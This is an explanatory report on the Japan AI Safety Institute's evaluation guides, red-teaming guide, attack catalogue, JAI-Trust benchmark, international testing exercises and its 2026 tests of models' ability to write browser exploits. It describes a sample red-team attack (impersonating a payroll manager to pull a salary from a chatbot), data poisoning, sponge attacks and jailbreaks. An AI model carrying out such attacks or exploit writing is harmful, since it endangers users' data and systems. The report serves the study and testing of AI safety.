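At the launch, METI assigned J-AISI to examine criteria and standards for safety evaluation. The publication dates below come from slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025).

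| Document | Planned date | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese translation of the NIST framework | End of March 2024 | 4 July 2024 |
| Crosswalk of terms | End of May | 30 April |
| Item-by-item crosswalk | End of May, later moved to August | 18 September |
| Guide to evaluation perspectives | July | 18 September |
| Guide to red teaming | August (draft) | 25 September (final) |

The translation was three months late, perhaps because of the checking involved. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), staff reviewed the wording with the American government, including the Departments of Commerce and State, so that both countries would interpret it the same way.

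For the crosswalk of terms, staff compared the Japanese and American definitions of seven elements of trustworthy AI and found them similar. Texts that define a term such as fairness in similar ways can still call for different actions from companies, so in the item-by-item crosswalk staff compared how the terms are used in context. AISI Japan reported small differences of emphasis and no major difference in the use of the main terms. A company that followed the Japanese guidelines could therefore expect few surprises in the American framework, though neither crosswalk assessed whether any product is safe.

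J-AISI built the guide to evaluation perspectives on this work. The guide is for people who develop or provide AI systems, and it covers what to check, who should check it and when. The checks come under six headings: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. J-AISI divided these into ten perspectives, with examples of risks and test items. Two of the ten are data quality and verifiability. J-AISI later turned these two into questions for an evaluator about whether the developer keeps proper track of where its data came from and whether it has written a system card, a document that describes an AI system and how it behaves.

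An evaluator can answer both questions from a company's paperwork, so an ordinary business can use the guide. But good records do not show that a system is harmless. J-AISI revised the guide on 28 March 2025, adding examples for multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

J-AISI also helps maintain the AI Guidelines for Business, on which it based its own guide. It runs the guidelines' study group jointly with METI, and the government issued revised versions of the guidelines in spring 2025 and March 2026.

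J-AISI has not taken on the accreditation role that Digital Watch reported in December 2023, but it has done related work. Its staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards in the year to March 2026, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). One corresponds to an international standard for the bodies that certify companies' management of AI. J-AISI is also studying "joint certification", which would combine a certificate for an organisation with one for its product. The product certificate matters because a well-run company can still sell a dangerous system. In May 2026, Murakami listed working out a concrete certification scheme among the institute's coming tasks.

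### From the red-teaming guide to a shared benchmark

METI had also asked J-AISI to examine how to carry out evaluations, and the red-teaming guide was its first substantial response. A team that follows the guide writes risk scenarios, which describe the harm it fears, and attack scenarios, which describe how someone might cause that harm. For a chatbot that searches a company's personnel files, a risk scenario might be that an employee learns a colleague's salary. In the matching attack scenario, a tester might pose as a payroll manager.

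J-AISI published a more practical version on 31 March 2025. It added the detailed procedure and sample reports from J-AISI's trial of the method on a prototype that looks up documents before it answers. The worked example covers only text, so a company whose product accepts images or speech would have to devise its own attacks for those inputs.

That month J-AISI also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems. The catalogue covers eleven types, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and sponge attacks, which use inputs designed to waste a system's computing power. The communications ministry used the catalogue as reference material for its own group on AI security.

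Companies still had to turn the general advice in these documents into test questions, and J-AISI acknowledged that the expertise this required was holding back evaluation. In September 2025 it released a free tool with its own test data, 19 months after the launch plan had mentioned a test environment without giving a date. For the automated tests, J-AISI planned to reuse existing software such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source tool, and add tests and questions based on the Japanese guide. About ten companies joined a task force in October to discuss improvements.

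The tool was meant mainly for companies testing their own systems. To compare systems from different companies, J-AISI also needed a benchmark, which means a fixed set of tasks scored the same way. It started a benchmark project with outside experts in October 2025. By May 2026 it was presenting the work as JAI-Trust, a project to build a Japanese benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI.

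Just under 500 people attended the JAI-Trust event on 21 May, in person or online, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. Eight groups presented their plans:

- bias
- risks from conversations with AI
- false and misleading information
- risks specific to particular fields
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards
- leaks of information
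- agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence
- security

Murakami told the audience that this benchmark would be the foundation of J-AISI's environment for evaluating AI. Her slides contrasted the British and American approach, in which the state builds its own ability to test, with a Japanese model in which government and industry write the benchmark together and the government then uses it. Companies know how their products fail, so their help should make the tests more realistic. But they also have a reason to steer the benchmark away from tests they expect their products to fail. J-AISI can limit this problem if it has enough experts of its own to overrule the companies.

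### Does J-AISI test frontier models?

In May 2026, J-AISI still did little AI evaluation of its own. Murakami said it was building up its staff and functions to do so, as the British institute had, which had already tested a range of models. To explain the urgency, she pointed to the American company Anthropic, which had recently held back its model Mythos because it was so capable at cyberattacks. She thought such abilities needed testing in practice.

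J-AISI published tests of its own on 2 and 30 October 2026, and *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. Staff measured how well models write exploits, programs that attack a computer through a flaw in its software. They focused mainly on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai has released both models' weights, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and modify the models, so Z.ai cannot cut off someone who misuses them. For comparison, J-AISI also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

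The test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model submits its exploit to a scoring tool, which runs the code and records what it achieves. Task scores range from 0 to 16, and a model gets 16 if its exploit can make the program run any code the attacker chooses. J-AISI generally gave each model one attempt per task, with up to 300 exchanges.

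GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, against 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2, which could have made the new model seem less dangerous. J-AISI staff read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it had written in those tasks earned nothing. They changed three reasoning settings, including whether the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. In the new run, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks and GLM-5.2 on none.

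Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI had published the same figure on 2 October, so it apparently did not run Claude again after revising the settings for the GLM models. This makes the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude less certain than the gap between the two GLM models. Other results support the high score for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported about 8.70, and the American institute reported about 9.8, although it counted the best of three attempts.

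J-AISI acknowledged the limits of the scores. It ran V8 alone, without a real browser's other defences, and the flaws were already public, so the models might have learned about them in training. It also warned that a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability, as its own first run had shown.

J-AISI therefore tests advanced models, but the known tests are few, cover one kind of danger and involve models already released. They needed no special access, because anyone can download the GLM models and Anthropic sells access to Claude. J-AISI signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026. J-AISI's annual report describes the Anthropic memorandum as serving "a trusted AI ecosystem" and mentions no access to unreleased models. There is no known evidence that J-AISI has tested any model before release.

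### International work

METI's other task for J-AISI was to work with similar institutes abroad. Much of that work has taken place through the institutes' international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the first meeting, Japan and Singapore jointly chaired the session on evaluating models in several languages. The subject matters to Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Japanese.

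In the network's joint exercises, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The second exercise produced a report on languages. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* dates the report's announcement to 11 February 2025. A detailed version followed in June.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercise's report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The named participants were the European Commission and eight countries, not including the United States.

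The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the aim was to bring the institutes' methods closer together. This is hard with agents because they take many steps and use tools, so a small difference in the surrounding software can change the result. J-AISI ran into this problem in October 2026, when the revised settings raised GLM-5.3's score more than thirteenfold.

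Several of J-AISI's partners have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Murakami's slides date that change to February 2026, but the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced it the week after the meeting, and J-AISI's annual report also gives December. Britain became the network's coordinator. J-AISI kept its name, though its October tests dealt with a security risk.

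In February 2026, the network published a paper on areas of agreement and open questions in evaluation. Members agreed, among other things, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. They later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces that document.

J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers took part. J-AISI presented JAI-Trust and its trials with companies in fields such as healthcare and robotics. The South Korean institute presented its work on evaluating models and on red teaming with multimodal systems, which J-AISI's own worked example does not cover. They also discussed evaluation across languages and cultures. As 春夏冬 points out, J-AISI's announcement mentioned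 no signed agreement or plan for joint work, so the immediate result was an exchange of knowledge.

J-AISI's practical ties to the Hiroshima AI Process consist mostly of meetings and are weaker than its account of its origins would suggest. J-AISI took part in a Tokyo meeting of countries that support the process in February 2025, and that August it posted news of a side event on the process and Japan's AI law. In January 2026 it held the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI with the Cabinet Office. Since early 2025 the process has also had a reporting framework, which developers use to describe how they apply the code of conduct. J-AISI includes the framework in its historical timeline, but its annual report for 2025 does not mention any role in running it or checking what companies report.

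### Legal status and staff

The number of ministries and agencies taking part in J-AISI grew from ten to thirteen when the health, agriculture and transport ministries joined. J-AISI often gives the total as twelve because it counts two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one.

Japan's parliament passed a law on AI in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Under the law, the government draws up a basic plan for AI, investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but Murakami's summary of the law lists no penalty for refusing. In March 2026, J-AISI planned to give technical support to these investigations, for instance into deepfakes or copyright infringement, and to supply information to help stop the distribution of high-risk AI products. In both cases, others would decide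 how to use its expertise. J-AISI's account of the law mentions no power for the institute to compel a developer to hand over a model.

In December 2025, a draft of the government's basic plan called for J-AISI to "immediately" double its staff from roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). A week later Takaichi set her goal of 200 staff, and on 23 December the cabinet approved the plan with the doubling included.

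Three months later, J-AISI had about 30 people, including part-time staff, the same number as in January 2025. The British institute had meanwhile grown from a staff of 100, according to Hiramoto's slides of June 2024, to about 200, according to J-AISI's report of March 2026. In May 2026, Murakami said the growth to 60 was still to come.

Money is probably only part of the difficulty. In both of its annual reports, J-AISI said that AI experts were scarce and that limits on the treatment of civil servants made them harder to recruit. It also described itself as a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies follow different rules for handling information, which slows decisions. The wording barely changed between February 2025 and March 2026, so the government had apparently not solved either problem. Murakami was still directing the institute part-time while working as an executive at the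 Sompo group.

J-AISI began to describe itself more ambitiously. In its first annual report, it called itself "an organization that supports the government's efforts related to AI safety". On a May 2026 slide, Murakami called it a "public third-party body" that verifies safety and reliability from an expert and neutral position (in translation). Her biography on the slide described the institute she joined in 2024 the same way, although METI had then asked it only to examine how others might test. The list of duties above the biography still used the 2024 wording.

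The October tests brought J-AISI closer to the new description, since neither Z.ai nor Anthropic controlled what it measured or published. J-AISI will find it harder to show neutrality toward Japanese companies, because it has staff on secondment from private companies, writes its benchmark with industry and aims to support the competitiveness of Japanese AI. As far as is known, it has not yet published a critical evaluation of a named Japanese model.
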